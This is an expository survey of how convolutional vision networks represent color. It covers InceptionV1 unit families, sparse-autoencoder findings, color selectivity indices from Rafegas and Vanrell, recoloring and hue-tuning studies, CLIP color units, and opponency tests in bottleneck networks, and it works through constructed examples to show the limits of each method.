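The evidence is stronger for families of units that differ in angle than for families that differ in hue. For curve detectors, Olah and colleagues describe rotating the images that excite one detector and checking that the others respond as expected. For the hue families, they present visualizations and weights. They also trained a network loosely modeled on InceptionV1 whose design forced half the units to come in 16 rotated copies. Its accuracy was very poor because they had not tuned it, but in mixed3b it learned counterparts of the original's curve, boundary, fur and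 divot detectors (a divot is a sharp curve that sticks out). That supports the families of rotated shapes. The network had no built-in symmetry for hue, so the result does not bear on the color families.

### What color units feed

Color-contrast units help to detect lines. In an example from Olah and colleagues, a horizontal line detector has positive weights on contrast units with horizontal boundaries and negative weights on those with vertical boundaries, whatever their hues. A vertical line detector has the opposite arrangement. An achromatic filter such as C does not respond to the edge between pure red and pure green, but a line detector with these extra inputs can.

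The boundary detectors in mixed3b combine many such cues, including color changes, to find the edges of objects. They largely ignore which side has which color. Olah's team thought the high-low frequency detectors were the most important cue.

Small circle and eye detectors seem to depend less on color, even though color center-surround units also respond to something round. Olah and colleagues traced the circle and eye detectors in mixed3a mainly to small curve and circle detectors in conv2d2, which are shape units. Color center-surround units remain a separate family in later layers. They appear in mixed3b alongside much more complex units, such as early head detectors, and Olah and colleagues found them as far up as the seventh or eighth layer.

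### Color features spread across several units

Some units fit no family because they respond to several unrelated patterns. Researchers call these units polysemantic. One explanation, superposition, is that a layer represents more features than it has units, so each feature is a combination of units and each unit contributes to several features. If so, a taxonomy of single units would miss some features.

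Sparse autoencoders are a tool for finding these combinations. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild a layer's responses from a longer list of features, under a penalty that keeps most features at zero for any given input:

x ≈ b + f₁(x)·d₁ + f₂(x)·d₂ + …

Here x is the list of responses at one position (64 numbers in conv2d1), b is a constant, each d is a fixed pattern across the units, and each f is the strength of that pattern in x. Gorton (2024) trained such autoencoders on the same five layers in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*. They had twice as many features as units in conv2d0, four times as many in conv2d1 and conv2d2, and eight times as many in mixed3a and mixed3b.

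The clearest result for color is that Gorton's autoencoder split unit 44 of conv2d1, which Olah's team had been unable to categorize, into several features: brightness gradients at various angles, color contrast, and complex Gabor patterns (stripes detected despite small shifts in position). The unit contributes to all of these features, so its output alone cannot distinguish a color boundary from a gradual change in brightness. The other units in each feature resolve the ambiguity. At least some color contrast in conv2d1 is therefore represented outside the units that the taxonomy classifies as color units.

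How much is hard to say, because Gorton called the work a very early report and gave examples rather than a survey, with most of the attention on curves. The sampling may also have underrepresented color features. Most positions, such as those in backgrounds, produce small responses, so Gorton saved computing time by sampling positions with large responses more often. A feature for broad areas of plain color might occur mostly at the positions sampled less often.

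Coverage of the last two layers is narrower still. Gorton trained only on the 3 × 3 branch of mixed3a, which has half of the layer's units, and only on the 5 × 5 branch of mixed3b, assuming that each feature would stay within the branch whose filter size suits it best. A later experiment on all of mixed3b showed that many features spread across branches. The most concentrated feature had about 80% of its positive weight in the 5 × 5 branch, and the features concentrated there tended to be curve detectors. Color features that rely on the other branches would not appear in the original results.

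Bozoukov (2025), in *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, trained sparse autoencoders on whole layers later in the network, from mixed4a to mixed4e. In mixed4d, color features drew largely on the 1 × 1 branch. Similarly, *Branch Specialization* (Voss, Goh and colleagues, 2021) describes how the color detectors in AlexNet's first layer formed on one of two separate branches.

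A second method could in principle find the hue families automatically. Gorton (2024), in *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry*, trained a network to predict mixed3b's responses to 32 versions of each image (16 rotations, each with and without a mirror flip) from its responses to the original alone. Each feature has one block of numbers per version, so comparing the blocks shows how the feature changes as the image is rotated or flipped. A curve feature matches itself only after a full turn, while a line feature also matches after half a turn. The features fell into clusters that largely agreed with the families Olah's team had made by hand and were more distinct than those from an ordinary sparse autoencoder.

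Gorton suggests hue rotation as a possible extension. If the hand-made color families are right, the blocks for a center-surround feature should match only after a full 360° hue rotation, while those for a black-and-white feature should hardly change. For a color-contrast feature, rotating the hue by 180° should have the same effect as rotating the image by 180°. The test would also have to control for brightness, which changes with hue even at fixed HSL lightness.

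More recently, researchers have questioned whether a family is best described as a set of separate features. *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) modified the sparse autoencoder so that its basic element is a block of several directions instead of one. In InceptionV1, one block of 16 directions covered curves at every angle. As the angle of a curve changed, the block's contribution traced a closed loop, and three regular patterns, repeating once, twice and three times per full turn, accounted for 89% of its variation. On this account, the ten curve units and the many curve features from ordinary autoencoders are parts of one continuous ring.

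Hue is also a circle, so the color families might be slices of a ring too. Fel and colleagues examined only curves in InceptionV1, so this remains a conjecture for color. If it is correct, the number of hue features an ordinary autoencoder finds would depend largely on how many features it has to divide the ring.

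## Measuring color selectivity from the images that excite a unit

Olah's team judged by eye which InceptionV1 units were color units. Other researchers wanted a number for each unit, so that they could rank thousands of units and compare layers or networks. The best-known measures come from Ivet Rafegas and Maria Vanrell of the Computer Vision Center in Barcelona. Their first attempt, in *Color spaces emerging from deep convolutional networks* (2016), worked backward from a unit's filter. They then used the images that excite a unit most.

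### The Neuron Feature

A unit may respond strongly to many photographs that have little in common except one patch. The Neuron Feature condenses those patches into a single picture. Rafegas, Vanrell and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Trained CNNs by Indexing Neuron Selectivity*, built it for every unit of VGG-M as follows:

1. Run the network on the ImageNet photographs and rank them by the unit's response.
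2. Keep at most 100 images, all with a response above 70% of the unit's highest response to any image.
3. Crop each image to the unit's receptive field. The crops are 7 pixels wide in VGG-M's first layer and 139 in its fifth.
4. Multiply each crop by its relative response and average the results, pixel by pixel.

As a formula, with Iⱼ for the j-th crop, aⱼ for the response to it, and N for the number of crops:

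NF = (1/N) · Σⱼ wⱼ Iⱼ, where wⱼ = aⱼ / a_max

The weights lie between 0.7 and 1, so the Neuron Feature is close to a plain average. If most of the crops show a red mushroom in the same place, the average does too. If the crops differ, the average is blurred and greyish. Rafegas and colleagues found both kinds in every layer.

A blurred Neuron Feature may mean that the unit has no clear preference, or that it has several. For example, some of the tolerant contrast units in InceptionV1's conv2d1 might respond to a red–cyan boundary whichever side is red. If half of such a unit's top crops show red (1, 0, 0) on the left and cyan (0, 1, 1) on the right, and the other half show the reverse, every pixel averages to (0.5, 0.5, 0.5). The Neuron Feature is then a uniform grey square, even though the unit responds only to color.

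### An index from the colors of the average

Rafegas and colleagues derived their first color selectivity index from this picture. They treated the color of each pixel in the Neuron Feature as a point in a space with one axis for intensity and two for color. Principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, then finds the direction v along which the points spread most. The index is the angle between v and the intensity axis b, divided by 90 degrees:

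α = (1/90) · arccos( b·v / (‖b‖ ‖v‖) )

The analysis weights each pixel by the inverse of its standard deviation across crops, so pixels that vary less count for more. This strengthens the effect of small colored areas.

The table gives the index for some constructed Neuron Features. The angles are the same in RGB, where the intensity axis is (1, 1, 1), because the usual opponent color space is a rotation of RGB.

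| Colors in the Neuron Feature | Direction of greatest spread | Angle | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black to white | (1, 1, 1) | 0° | 0 |
| Dim orange to bright orange | (4, 2, 1) | 28.1° | 0.31 |
| Black to red | (1, 0, 0) | 54.7° | 0.61 |
| Red to cyan | (1, −1, −1) | 70.5° | 0.78 |
| Red to green | (1, −1, 0) | 90° | 1 |

The orange row shows a weakness in the index. Principal component analysis normally subtracts the mean color first, so it measures how colors vary within the picture and ignores how far the mean is from grey. If Rafegas and colleagues followed that convention, a unit that prefers a plain orange patch with some shading gets only 0.31, while one that prefers a red–green edge gets 1, so the index would favor double-opponent units over single-opponent ones.

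By this index, about 40% of the units in VGG-M's first layer were color-selective (about 38 of 96), as were 30% in the second (about 77 of 256) and around 20% in each of the last three (about 100 of 512). One unit in the fourth layer responded to red mushrooms. Two related networks, VGG-F and VGG-S, gave similar results.

Rafegas and colleagues interpret the falling shares as a sign that deeper units tend to become indifferent to color, though color remains important at every level. Some of the fall could come from averaging the top crops. Deeper units tolerate more variation, so their top crops have less in common and average to greyer Neuron Features. This lowers the index even for a unit that needs color to respond.

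### Comparing a patch with its greyscale copy

The later index avoids this problem by returning to the unit's responses. In *Color encoding in biologically inspired convolutional neural networks* (2018), Rafegas and Vanrell took each unit's top crops, converted them to greyscale, and measured how much of the response remained. Sanchez-Cesteros, Rincon and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Skip Connection for Enhanced Color Selectivity in CNN Architectures*, give the formula as

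CSI = 1 − (Σⱼ w′ⱼ) / (Σⱼ wⱼ)

where wⱼ is the relative response to the color crop and w′ⱼ the relative response to its greyscale copy. A unit that responds equally to both has an index of 0, and one that stops responding without color has an index of 1. Here is a small constructed example with three crops per unit:

| Unit | Responses to color crops | Responses to greyscale copies | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
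| Prefers red patches | 1.0, 0.9, 0.8 (sum 2.7) | 0.20, 0.15, 0.19 (sum 0.54) | 1 − 0.54/2.7 = 0.80 |
| Prefers stripes | 1.0, 0.9, 0.8 (sum 2.7) | 1.0, 0.8, 0.8 (sum 2.6) | 1 − 2.6/2.7 = 0.04 |

The red–cyan unit with the uniform grey Neuron Feature has an index of 1 here because none of its crops excite it in greyscale.

According to Flachot, the 2018 study found that an average of 32% of VGG-M's units were color-selective. The shares from the earlier index average 26% across the five layers, or 22% if each unit counts equally. Lower shares would be expected if averaging had hidden some color units, but the two studies may also have used different thresholds for selectivity, and the choice of threshold matters a good deal. *Planckian Jitter* (Zini, Gomez-Villa and colleagues, 2022), which applied the index to networks trained without labels, treated units above 0.25 as highly selective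 and units below 0.1 as practically colorblind. A unit at 0.25 still responds three quarters as strongly to greyscale copies of the images.

Sanchez-Cesteros and colleagues checked whether the choice of position affects the index. In the last convolutional block of the networks they studied, they represented each unit by one active, central position. The index at that position differed from the unit's average over all positions by 0.07, which they considered insignificant. This difference is small next to an index of 0.8, but large enough to move a unit across a cut-off of 0.1. They also found that the top crops vary less in hue when a unit's index is higher. Crops for a unit with a high index had hues in one narrow range, while those for a unit with a low index included yellows, whites, greens and blues.

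The index measures whether a unit needs color to respond, so a unit can have a high index without preferring any hue. Greyscale conversion usually computes 0.299R + 0.587G + 0.114B, which turns both pure red and a dull green of (0, 0.51, 0) into a grey of 0.299. An edge between the two disappears in greyscale. A unit that detects edges of every kind would have a high index if its top crops happened to include many edges like this one.

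The index can also miss units that color switches off, such as the black-and-white units in InceptionV1's mixed3a. A patch of strong red can silence such a unit completely, but its top crops should already be close to grey, so converting them to greyscale changes almost nothing. The index is therefore near 0, as it would be for a stripe detector that ignores color.

### Units with two preferred colors

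Rafegas and Vanrell classed color-selective units as single-color or double-color, according to whether the images that excited a unit had one main hue or two. In the first layer of VGG-M, the two colors tended to be roughly opposite, and the pairs fell along four axes: black–white, red–cyan, blue–yellow and magenta–green. The last three are the complementary pairs of the RGB hue circle. In the second layer, the units covered more hues, but the opposite pairs lay mostly along a single bluish–orangish axis. In an earlier paper, *Color Representation in CNNs* (2017), they had used ImageNet photographs and synthetic versions of them and described a similar sequence, with opponent colors early in the network and a wide sampling of the hue circle after the first layer.

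A unit's top images show only what excites it, though Rafegas and Vanrell took the opposite pairs as evidence of opponency. As an example, suppose two constructed units, P and Q, each take input from a left and a right position. The redness of a position, c = R − (G + B)/2, is 1 for red, −1 for cyan and 0 for any grey. P computes c on the left minus c on the right. Q adds the rectified outputs of two earlier units, one that detects red on the left and one that detects cyan on the right.

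| Image | P | Q |
|---|---|---|
| Red on the left, cyan on the right | 2 | 2 |
| Greyscale copy of that image | 0 | 0 |
| Uniform red | 0 | 1 |
| Uniform cyan | 0 | 1 |
| Cyan on the left, red on the right | −2 | 0 |
| Black | 0 | 0 |

Units P and Q both respond most to red beside cyan, so they have the same top images, the same Neuron Feature and the same greyscale index of 1. P is opponent because the reversed edge takes its response below its response to black. No image takes Q below its response to black, so Q is non-opponent. Red excites it in one place and cyan in another, but neither color inhibits it. A first-layer unit cannot behave like Q because it has no rectified units beneath it, and its weights can be read directly. From the second layer on, a double-color label does not show whether a unit is opponent, and determining that requires a test that includes inhibition.

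### Recoloring the preferred image

Flachot and Gegenfurtner (2021), in *Color for object recognition*, came closer to such a test. They studied AlexNet, VGG-16 and VGG-19. Like Rafegas and Vanrell, they began with the image patches that most excite each unit, taken from the 1.2 million ImageNet training photographs. They then altered the colors in those patches and recorded how the response changed.

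The method first divides each patch into segments using k-means clustering, which groups pixels of similar color. A patch showing an orange bird against the sky might split into an orange segment and a blue one. The method then varies the hue and chroma (color strength) of one segment at a time, keeping the pattern of light and dark the same. This gives a tuning curve for each segment while preserving the shape that excites the unit.

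The design was meant to keep the shape. In an earlier study, Flachot had tested AlexNet with colored disks on a grey background, and units in late layers responded much more weakly than units in early layers. The disks had too little structure for units that respond to parts of objects.

Flachot used these tuning curves to find that double-opponent units are common in AlexNet's first layer and the fourth layer of the VGG networks. Flachot calls a unit single-opponent if it prefers one hue across its whole receptive field, and double-opponent if it prefers different hues in different segments. The change from one type to the other was gradual, and some units in deeper layers preferred as many as three hues, each in its own segment.

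These labels depend mainly on how many hues a unit prefers and where, so they are looser than the physiologists' definitions. P and Q would both be labeled as preferring two hues in two segments, but recoloring can distinguish them. Both respond most strongly to red beside cyan, and replacing the red with grey reduces both responses from 2 to 1. Replacing it with cyan instead reduces P's response to 0 and Q's to 1, so only P responds less to cyan in that segment than to grey.

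Flachot reports that a segment in a hue the unit does not prefer usually produced a lower response than the same segment in grey. This is better evidence for opposition than any pair of preferred colors, although the baseline is a grey segment inside an otherwise ideal patch, whereas Harris and colleagues used a black image.

Some units were exceptions and preferred two hues within the same segment, the second usually about 180° from the first. For example, such a unit might respond to both orange and blue at the same position, and more weakly to the hues between them. Its top images would contain opposite colors, so an observer could easily mistake it for an opponent unit, even though both colors excite it at that position.

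Flachot and Gegenfurtner also found high color sensitivity in the last convolutional layer of all three networks, which seems to conflict with the falling share of color-selective units in VGG-M. Two differences in method could explain this. Averaged crops grow greyer with depth, whereas the recolored patches that Flachot and Gegenfurtner used stay sharp. They also measured how strongly responses depend on color instead of counting the units above a cut-off. However, their method may miss some preferences of a unit that has several unrelated ones, because the patches that excite it most may represent only one.

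### Whole images and single hues

Engilberge, Collins and Süsstrunk, in *Color Representation in Deep Neural Networks* (2017), ran VGG-19 and AlexNet on two sets of photographs, about 3,000 images of 20 kinds of object and 15,000 images of 15 kinds. They averaged each unit's response over the positions in each image and then over all the images, rather than only its top images, and subtracted the average for greyscale versions of the same images. They called a unit color-sensitive if the size of this difference exceeded twice the standard deviation of the differences in its layer.

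About 7.1% of units in every layer of VGG-19 were classed as color-sensitive, far below the shares in VGG-M. Flachot attributes the gap to the photographs, which showed things like planes and sheep that have no characteristic color. The cut-off of two standard deviations probably matters at least as much. The differences in a layer centered close to zero, and if they were normally distributed, about 5% would exceed the cut-off however strongly the layer depended on color. For any distribution centered on zero, the share cannot exceed 25%, so this method could not detect that 40% of a layer's units were color-sensitive. The steady 7.1% therefore reflects the cut-off more than the network. The average difference, which involves no cut-off, is more informative, and it fell with depth.

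The absolute value of the difference can count black-and-white units as color-sensitive, which is an advantage over the greyscale index. These units respond more to greyscale images than to color ones, so their difference is large and negative. However, averaging over all images can cancel the effect in an opponent unit. If a unit gives 0.5 to every greyscale image, 1 to reddish images and 0 to bluish ones, and the set contains equal numbers of reddish and bluish images, the average difference is zero.

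Engilberge and colleagues then showed the color-sensitive units 100 uniform images, each filled with one fully saturated hue, in equal steps around the hue circle. They plotted each unit's response against hue and found that most units had one or two peaks. One unit in the fifth block of VGG-19 peaked at yellow, and the photographs that excited it most were nearly all of yellow buses. Another, in a fully connected layer, responded to both red and green. A unit in the fourth block responded to almost every hue except one. A search for preferred colors would miss this unit because it is distinguished by the color it does not respond to.

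Some color-sensitive units did not respond to any of the 100 images. Engilberge and colleagues thought that these units needed shapes or texture. Flachot criticizes the method because a perfectly balanced double-opponent unit would also fail to respond. A peak at a particular hue also does not always show a preference for that hue, because a unit that merely adds the three channels would peak at yellow, cyan and magenta.

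### Matching units to color names

Network Dissection includes color names among its human-annotated concepts. It scores a unit against a concept by intersection over union, which is the area where the unit responds strongly and the concept is present, divided by the area where either holds. If a unit responds strongly over 100 pixels, red covers 300 pixels, and 40 pixels belong to both, the unit's score for red is 40/360, or about 0.11.

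A results page from MIT CSAIL, the laboratory behind the method, lists labels for the 96 first-layer units of one network. Only ten units score at least 0.04, the page's threshold for a match. Six of the ten have color labels (two red, two blue, one orange and one purple), and the others are labeled "veined" or "sky". The highest color score is 0.11, for red. Seven more units have color labels but score below the threshold, including two labeled white.

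Color names are among this vocabulary's better descriptions of first-layer units, but they still describe those units poorly. Each unit gets the single concept that fits best, so the label for a unit that responds where red meets cyan can name at most one color. The labels also cannot show what lowers a unit's response. Rafegas and Vanrell's double-color category at least records that two colors are involved.

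### Color-selective units in CLIP

All the networks above learned to sort photographs into categories. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, instead learned to match images with text, using 400 million pairs from the internet. In *Color in Visual-Language Models*, Arias, Baldrich and Vanrell (2025) applied the greyscale index to a version of CLIP whose image encoder is a convolutional network similar to ResNet. For each unit, they used the 100 ImageNet patches that excited it most.

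CLIP had a slightly smaller share of color-selective units than object classifiers. Arias and colleagues suggest that pattern units, which CLIP needs to read text in images, replaced some of the color units. That is plausible, but they compared CLIP's chart with the 2018 chart for a different architecture. Isolating the effect of training on text would require a classifier with the same architecture as CLIP's encoder.

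The hues that CLIP's color units prefer were distributed much like the hues in ImageNet, with a correlation of 0.965. A summary of Rafegas's doctoral thesis, CVC's *Color in Visual Recognition* (2017), reports a similarly strong correlation between color selectivity and the color bias of the dataset for an object classifier. Some of the CLIP correlation could come from the images used for the measurement, rather than from the network learning the colors it sees most often. A unit's preferred hue is taken from its Neuron Feature, an average of the 100 ImageNet patches that excite it most. If ImageNet contains far more orange than purple, a unit that responds equally to both will have mostly orange patches in its top 100, and its Neuron Feature will look orange. Repeating the measurement with images in which every hue is equally common would show how much of the correlation comes from this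 effect.

Arias and colleagues also adapted the method to separate a color from its name. They made 495,000 images of color words, each printed in a color other than the one it names and on a background of a third color. For each unit, they identified the labels that recurred among the images that excited it most. Some units responded to a particular color in the letters or the background, and others to a particular written word in any color. A smaller group responded to all three, such as red letters, a red background and the word "red". These units appeared in earlier layers than the units for whole concepts that other researchers had found in CLIP. Arias and colleagues attribute this difference to color being a simple property.

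## Testing for opponency with tuning curves

Photographs that excite a unit can't show whether any color lowers its response. Harris and colleagues (2020; journal version 2021) instead showed every unit the same fixed set of simple images, as physiologists do. They applied this test to 2,490 small networks under nine sets of conditions.

### A network with a narrow second layer

Lindsey, Ocko and colleagues (2019), in *A Unified Theory of Early Visual Representations from Retina to Cortex*, designed the network to explain why receptive fields differ between the retina and the primary visual cortex (V1). The retina's output cells have round receptive fields in which light at the center and light around it have opposite effects, while most V1 cells prefer edges at a particular angle. Lindsey and colleagues suspected that the cause of this difference was the optic nerve, which has far fewer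 fibers than the visual cortex has cells.

Their network has one part that models the retina and one that models the cortex. The retinal part has a convolutional layer of 32 units, then a bottleneck layer of 1 to 32 units. The cortical part has up to four more convolutional layers of 32 units each, then a fully connected layer of 1,024 units and an output for each class. All the convolutional filters are 9 × 9 pixels with a stride of 1, and a rectifier follows each convolutional layer. Lindsey and colleagues trained every version ten times, from different random starting weights, on greyscale copies of the CIFAR-10 images.

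When the bottleneck had one, two or four units, those units had center-surround receptive fields, and units in the next layer mostly preferred edges. When it had 32 units, units in the second layer already preferred edges and no center-surround units appeared. When the network had two narrow layers in a row, both developed center-surround units, and edge units formed only in the wider layer after them.

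Narrowing a convolutional layer reduces both its number of outputs and the number of different filters it can have. To separate these effects, Lindsey and colleagues let every position learn its own filter while keeping the number of outputs small. Center-surround receptive fields still formed, so they seem to depend on the small number of outputs.

Harris and colleagues kept the design but gave the network color images. They used bottlenecks of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 units and zero to four later layers, with ten repeats of each combination, for 300 networks per full set. They also added a mild penalty on large weights and randomly shifted and mirrored the training images, because they could not otherwise reproduce the original accuracy.

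### From responses to labels

The test has three parts:

1. Record the unit's response to a black image, in which every input value is zero. This is the baseline.
2. Record its responses to high-contrast greyscale gratings, which are stripes whose brightness rises and falls as a sine wave. The gratings cover a range of angles, spatial frequencies and phases (the position of the stripes).
3. Record its responses to 360 uniform images, one for each whole degree of hue, all with a saturation of 1 and a lightness of 0.5.

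A unit is opponent if its responses fall on both sides of the baseline, non-opponent if they fall on only one side, and unresponsive if they stay at the baseline. Each unit gets one label from its responses to gratings and another from its responses to hues. Double-opponent units are opponent for both.

The unit's tuning curve plots its responses to the 360 hues against hue. In a constructed example, filter A sums R − G over two positions and adds a bias of 2, so its response to black is 2.

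| Hue | 0° (red) | 30° (orange) | 60° (yellow) | 90° | 120° (green) | 180° (cyan) | 240° (blue) | 300° (magenta) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

The curve crosses the baseline at yellow and again at blue, so the unit is hue-opponent. If the unit had the same weights but a bias of 0, the rectifier would hide the inhibition, and the test would label the unit non-opponent.

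Harris and colleagues seem to apply their rules to the rectified output, since they remark that an unresponsive unit is probably stuck at zero. If so, a unit can count as opponent only if its output for black is positive.

An earlier workshop paper by Harris, Mihai and Hare, *Spatial and Colour Opponency in Anatomically Constrained Deep Networks* (2019), classified a unit as unresponsive if it responded equally to every hue, whatever its response to black. A unit that gives 0.5 to black and 0.8 to every hue is therefore unresponsive under the 2019 rule but non-opponent under the 2020 rule. Counts of opponent units can be compared between the two papers, but counts of unresponsive and non-opponent units cannot.

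A unit's receptive field can look opponent even when its tuning curves show that it isn't. Lindsey and colleagues drew receptive fields from the gradient, which shows how the response changes when each pixel of a blank image changes slightly. Harris and colleagues did the same for a network with four bottleneck units, and one unit looked like a red–blue or magenta–cyan center-surround detector. But that unit responded above its baseline to every hue, with a peak near 240° (blue), and to every grating, so it was non-opponent in both color and space. The other three units were double-opponent.

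### Opponency gathers in the bottleneck

As the bottleneck narrowed, its share of hue-opponent units rose, nearing 100% when it had a single unit. Over the same range, the share fell in the next layer and rose in the layer after that. The results with gratings were similar. With a narrow bottleneck, the vast majority of bottleneck units were spatially opponent, while most units in the next layer were not. With a wide bottleneck, the layers had roughly equal shares of spatially opponent units. Most hue-opponent units were also spatially opponent, so the counts of double-opponent units followed much the same pattern.

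A one-unit bottleneck contributes one unit per network, so the figure near 100% is based on ten units for each number of later layers, compared with 320 at a width of 32.

Harris and colleagues suggest that a tight bottleneck forces the network to learn an efficient code for color. The next layer passes this code on, and its units prefer particular hues but are not opponent.

The rectifier may also explain some of the decline in opponency at greater widths. A single rectified output can signal both a change toward red and a change toward green only if it rests above zero. A wide layer can instead divide the signal between two opposite units, such as the pairs that Shang and colleagues found in AlexNet's first layer. If both units rest at zero, neither can fall below its baseline, so the test labels both non-opponent, even though together they carry the full comparison between red and green.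 Applying the rules to the sums before the rectifier would test this explanation.

The number of later layers also affects opponency, which was consistently lower in the last convolutional layer and higher in the one before it. The workshop paper found that adding a layer shifted this pattern one layer later, and concluded that a layer's distance from the output matters more than its distance from the input. In a network with only one convolutional layer after the bottleneck, the bottleneck is also the second-to-last, so its narrowness and its position both raise its opponency. Networks with more later layers better isolate the bottleneck's effect.

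### Four known filters in the test

The four two-position filters constructed earlier are useful here because their weights are known. Besides A, they are B, which reverses the R − G comparison between the two positions; C, which compares total light on the left and right; and D, which subtracts green on the right from red on the left. Harris and colleagues did not test these filters. The values below come from applying their rules by hand, with a bias of 3 that keeps every sum from dropping below zero, so the rectifier changes nothing. The values are the largest fall and rise from the baseline, for gratings fine enough to make one position white and the other black.

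| Filter | Change across hues | Hue label | Change across gratings | Spatial label | Double-opponent in the test? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −2 to +2 | opponent | 0 | unresponsive | no |
| B | 0 | unresponsive | −0 to +0 | unresponsive | no |
| C | 0 | unresponsive | −3 to +3 | opponent | no |
| D | −1 to +1 | opponent | −1 to +1 | opponent | yes |

The test labels A and C reasonably but misclassifies B and D. It cannot distinguish B, the textbook double-opponent filter, from a unit that responds to nothing.

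Harris and colleagues describe opponency in both hue and space as one interpretation of double opponency. But physiologists also look for a strong response to color patterns, and the test doesn't include any color patterns.

In the narrowest networks, all information about the image passes through a single bottleneck unit. If that unit were like B, later layers could detect some color boundaries but no black-and-white edges or uniform colors. A unit like D passes on a mixture of brightness and color, which seems much more useful for recognizing objects. The near-100% figure is therefore good evidence that bottleneck units are excited by some colors and inhibited by others, and likewise for brightness patterns, but weak evidence that they detect color boundaries.

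#### Small residues and the missing tolerance

Trained filters are never exactly balanced, and the test has no tolerance, so a tiny imbalance can decide the label. Here are two slightly unbalanced versions of B, with their changes from the baseline:

| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Left weights (R, G, B) | (1.02, −1, 0) | (1.02, −1, 0) |
| Right weights (R, G, B) | (−1, 0.99, 0) | (−1, 1.01, 0) |
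| Uniform red | +0.02 | +0.02 |
| Uniform green | −0.01 | +0.01 |
| White on the left, black on the right | +0.02 | +0.02 |
| Black on the left, white on the right | −0.01 | +0.01 |
| Red on the left, green on the right | +2.01 | +2.03 |
| Label | double-opponent | non-opponent |

The two filters do almost the same thing, and both respond about a hundred times more strongly to the red–green edge than to any stimulus in the test. They get different labels because one of their weights differs by 0.02.

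Harris and colleagues did not include a tolerance because each unit responds on its own scale, so a fixed margin could be large for one unit and negligible for another. Setting the margin as a fraction of each unit's own range would solve that problem, but it would not help here. Version 1 rises by at most 0.02 across the test images, so a fall of 0.01 looks substantial. The fall looks trivial only compared with the response to a red–green edge, which the test does not measure.

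Adding red–green gratings of different frequencies would fix much of this. A responds to uniform red but not to the red–green edge, while B does the opposite. D gives 1 for uniform red and 0 for the red–green edge, so it would no longer pass as double-opponent. Vision researchers also vary the fineness of color patterns to separate single-opponent from double-opponent cells. Nunez, Gordon and Shapley (2026), in *Chromatic Evoked Potentials produced by single-opponent and double-opponent cells in human V1*, recorded electrical responses from the human visual cortex to test whether its color cells fall into these two groups, which are known from monkeys.

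Greyscale gratings are more suitable for this test than filter B suggests. De and Horwitz (2022) point out that the standard definition of a "simple cell", which is based on the response to a moving black-and-white grating, probably includes many double-opponent cells in macaque monkeys. So real double-opponent cells often respond to brightness patterns, and many might pass the spatial half of the test. They also tend to respond weakly to uniform color, and with no tolerance, a weak response is enough to pass the hue half.

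#### Why black is a sensible baseline

For a first-layer unit, the result of the hue test depends only on the unit's total weights on red, green and blue. The channels of the test colors lie between 0 and 1, so if no total is negative, no hue can lower the response below the response to black. If one total is positive and another is negative, the pure color for the first channel raises the response and the pure color for the second lowers it. Before the rectifier, a first-layer unit is therefore hue-opponent exactly when its totals have mixed signs. The test misses B because the arrangement of the weights across the filter doesn't affect the result.

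With mid-grey as the baseline, almost every unit would count as opponent. A color and its complement add up to white, so they lie at equal distances from mid-grey in opposite directions, and if one raises a linear unit's sum, the other lowers it by the same amount. Even a unit that just adds the three channels would pass, because yellow gives it a larger sum than grey does and blue gives it a smaller one. Black is a stricter baseline and probably a better one for first-layer units.

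### Which conditions produce opponency

Harris and colleagues repeated the experiment under other conditions to find out where the opponency comes from. Networks with random starting weights never showed spatial or hue opponency, and most of their units were non-opponent. Harris and colleagues conclude that training produces all the opponency in their networks.

That conclusion may be too strong. The starting weights are equally likely to be positive or negative, so in a first layer the three channel totals would have mixed signs about three times in four. Most of those units would be hue-opponent before the rectifier. Harris and colleagues report on the second layer onward, where random sums should also often take both signs, so a complete absence of opponency needs an explanation. The biases may provide one. If they all start at zero, a black image gives exactly zero in every layer, and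 a rectified output cannot drop below that. The control would then show only that training raises units' resting outputs above zero, not that it creates their color comparisons.

A second control avoids some of this difficulty. Harris and colleagues drew the weights from a normal distribution with the same mean and variance as the filters at the same depth in a trained network. Some opponency appeared, so part of it follows from simple statistics of the weights. But unlike in the trained networks, opponency was not concentrated in the bottleneck, and some units were unresponsive. This is better evidence that the pattern across layers depends on training.

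The gratings also detected spatial opponency in networks trained on greyscale images, where Lindsey and colleagues had already found center-surround and edge units. The distribution across layers was much the same. This is a useful check on the spatial part of the test, but it cannot validate the hue part.

Other image sets gave mixed results:

| Images | Classes | Size in pixels | Hue opponency in the bottleneck | Layers after the bottleneck |
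|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 objects | 10 | 32 × 32 | Near 100% with one unit | Falls in the next layer, then returns |
| Street View house numbers | 10 | 32 × 32 | Low, rising only slightly as the bottleneck narrows | Little change with bottleneck width |
| Intel natural scenes | 6 | 128 × 128 | High, with a pattern much like CIFAR-10's | Both layers alike, except with one bottleneck unit |
| ImageNet photographs | 1,000 | 128 × 128 | Higher with a narrow bottleneck, then drops quickly with width | Part of the CIFAR-10 pattern, in the narrowest networks only |

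Color is of little use for reading house numbers, and the largest networks exceeded 90% accuracy on them with little color opponency, though spatial opponency remained common in the bottleneck. So a narrow layer produces color opponency only when that opponency helps with the task.

The ImageNet result is harder to interpret because the networks learned the task poorly. They reached only 5% to 20% accuracy, though this is far above the 0.1% expected from guessing. Harris and colleagues also ran three repeats instead of ten because of limited hardware. The scene networks received images of the same size and reached up to 80% accuracy, and their units were opponent much more often. Poor learning could explain the low counts of opponent units on ImageNet, but the scene set also has far fewer classes, and no experiment varied one factor while holding the other fixed. Harris and colleagues wrote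 that a proper test would require a network capable of learning ImageNet.

In another control, Harris and colleagues cut each CIFAR-10 image into squares and shuffled them, which breaks up shapes but leaves every pixel's color unchanged. Spatial opponency in the bottleneck fell moderately, and color opponency fell by about as much. Missing color cannot explain the drop in color opponency. Color may instead have been less useful to the networks once it no longer belonged to a recognizable shape. Shuffling the channels, which removes consistent color, eliminated most color opponency and left spatial opponency in place.

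### Later layers and the limits of simple images

The argument from channel totals holds only for first-layer units, because their sums are linear in the pixels. Lindsey and colleagues found that bottleneck units were nearly linear when several layers followed them and more non-linear when few did. In later layers, a response below the baseline does not necessarily mean that a color inhibits the unit.

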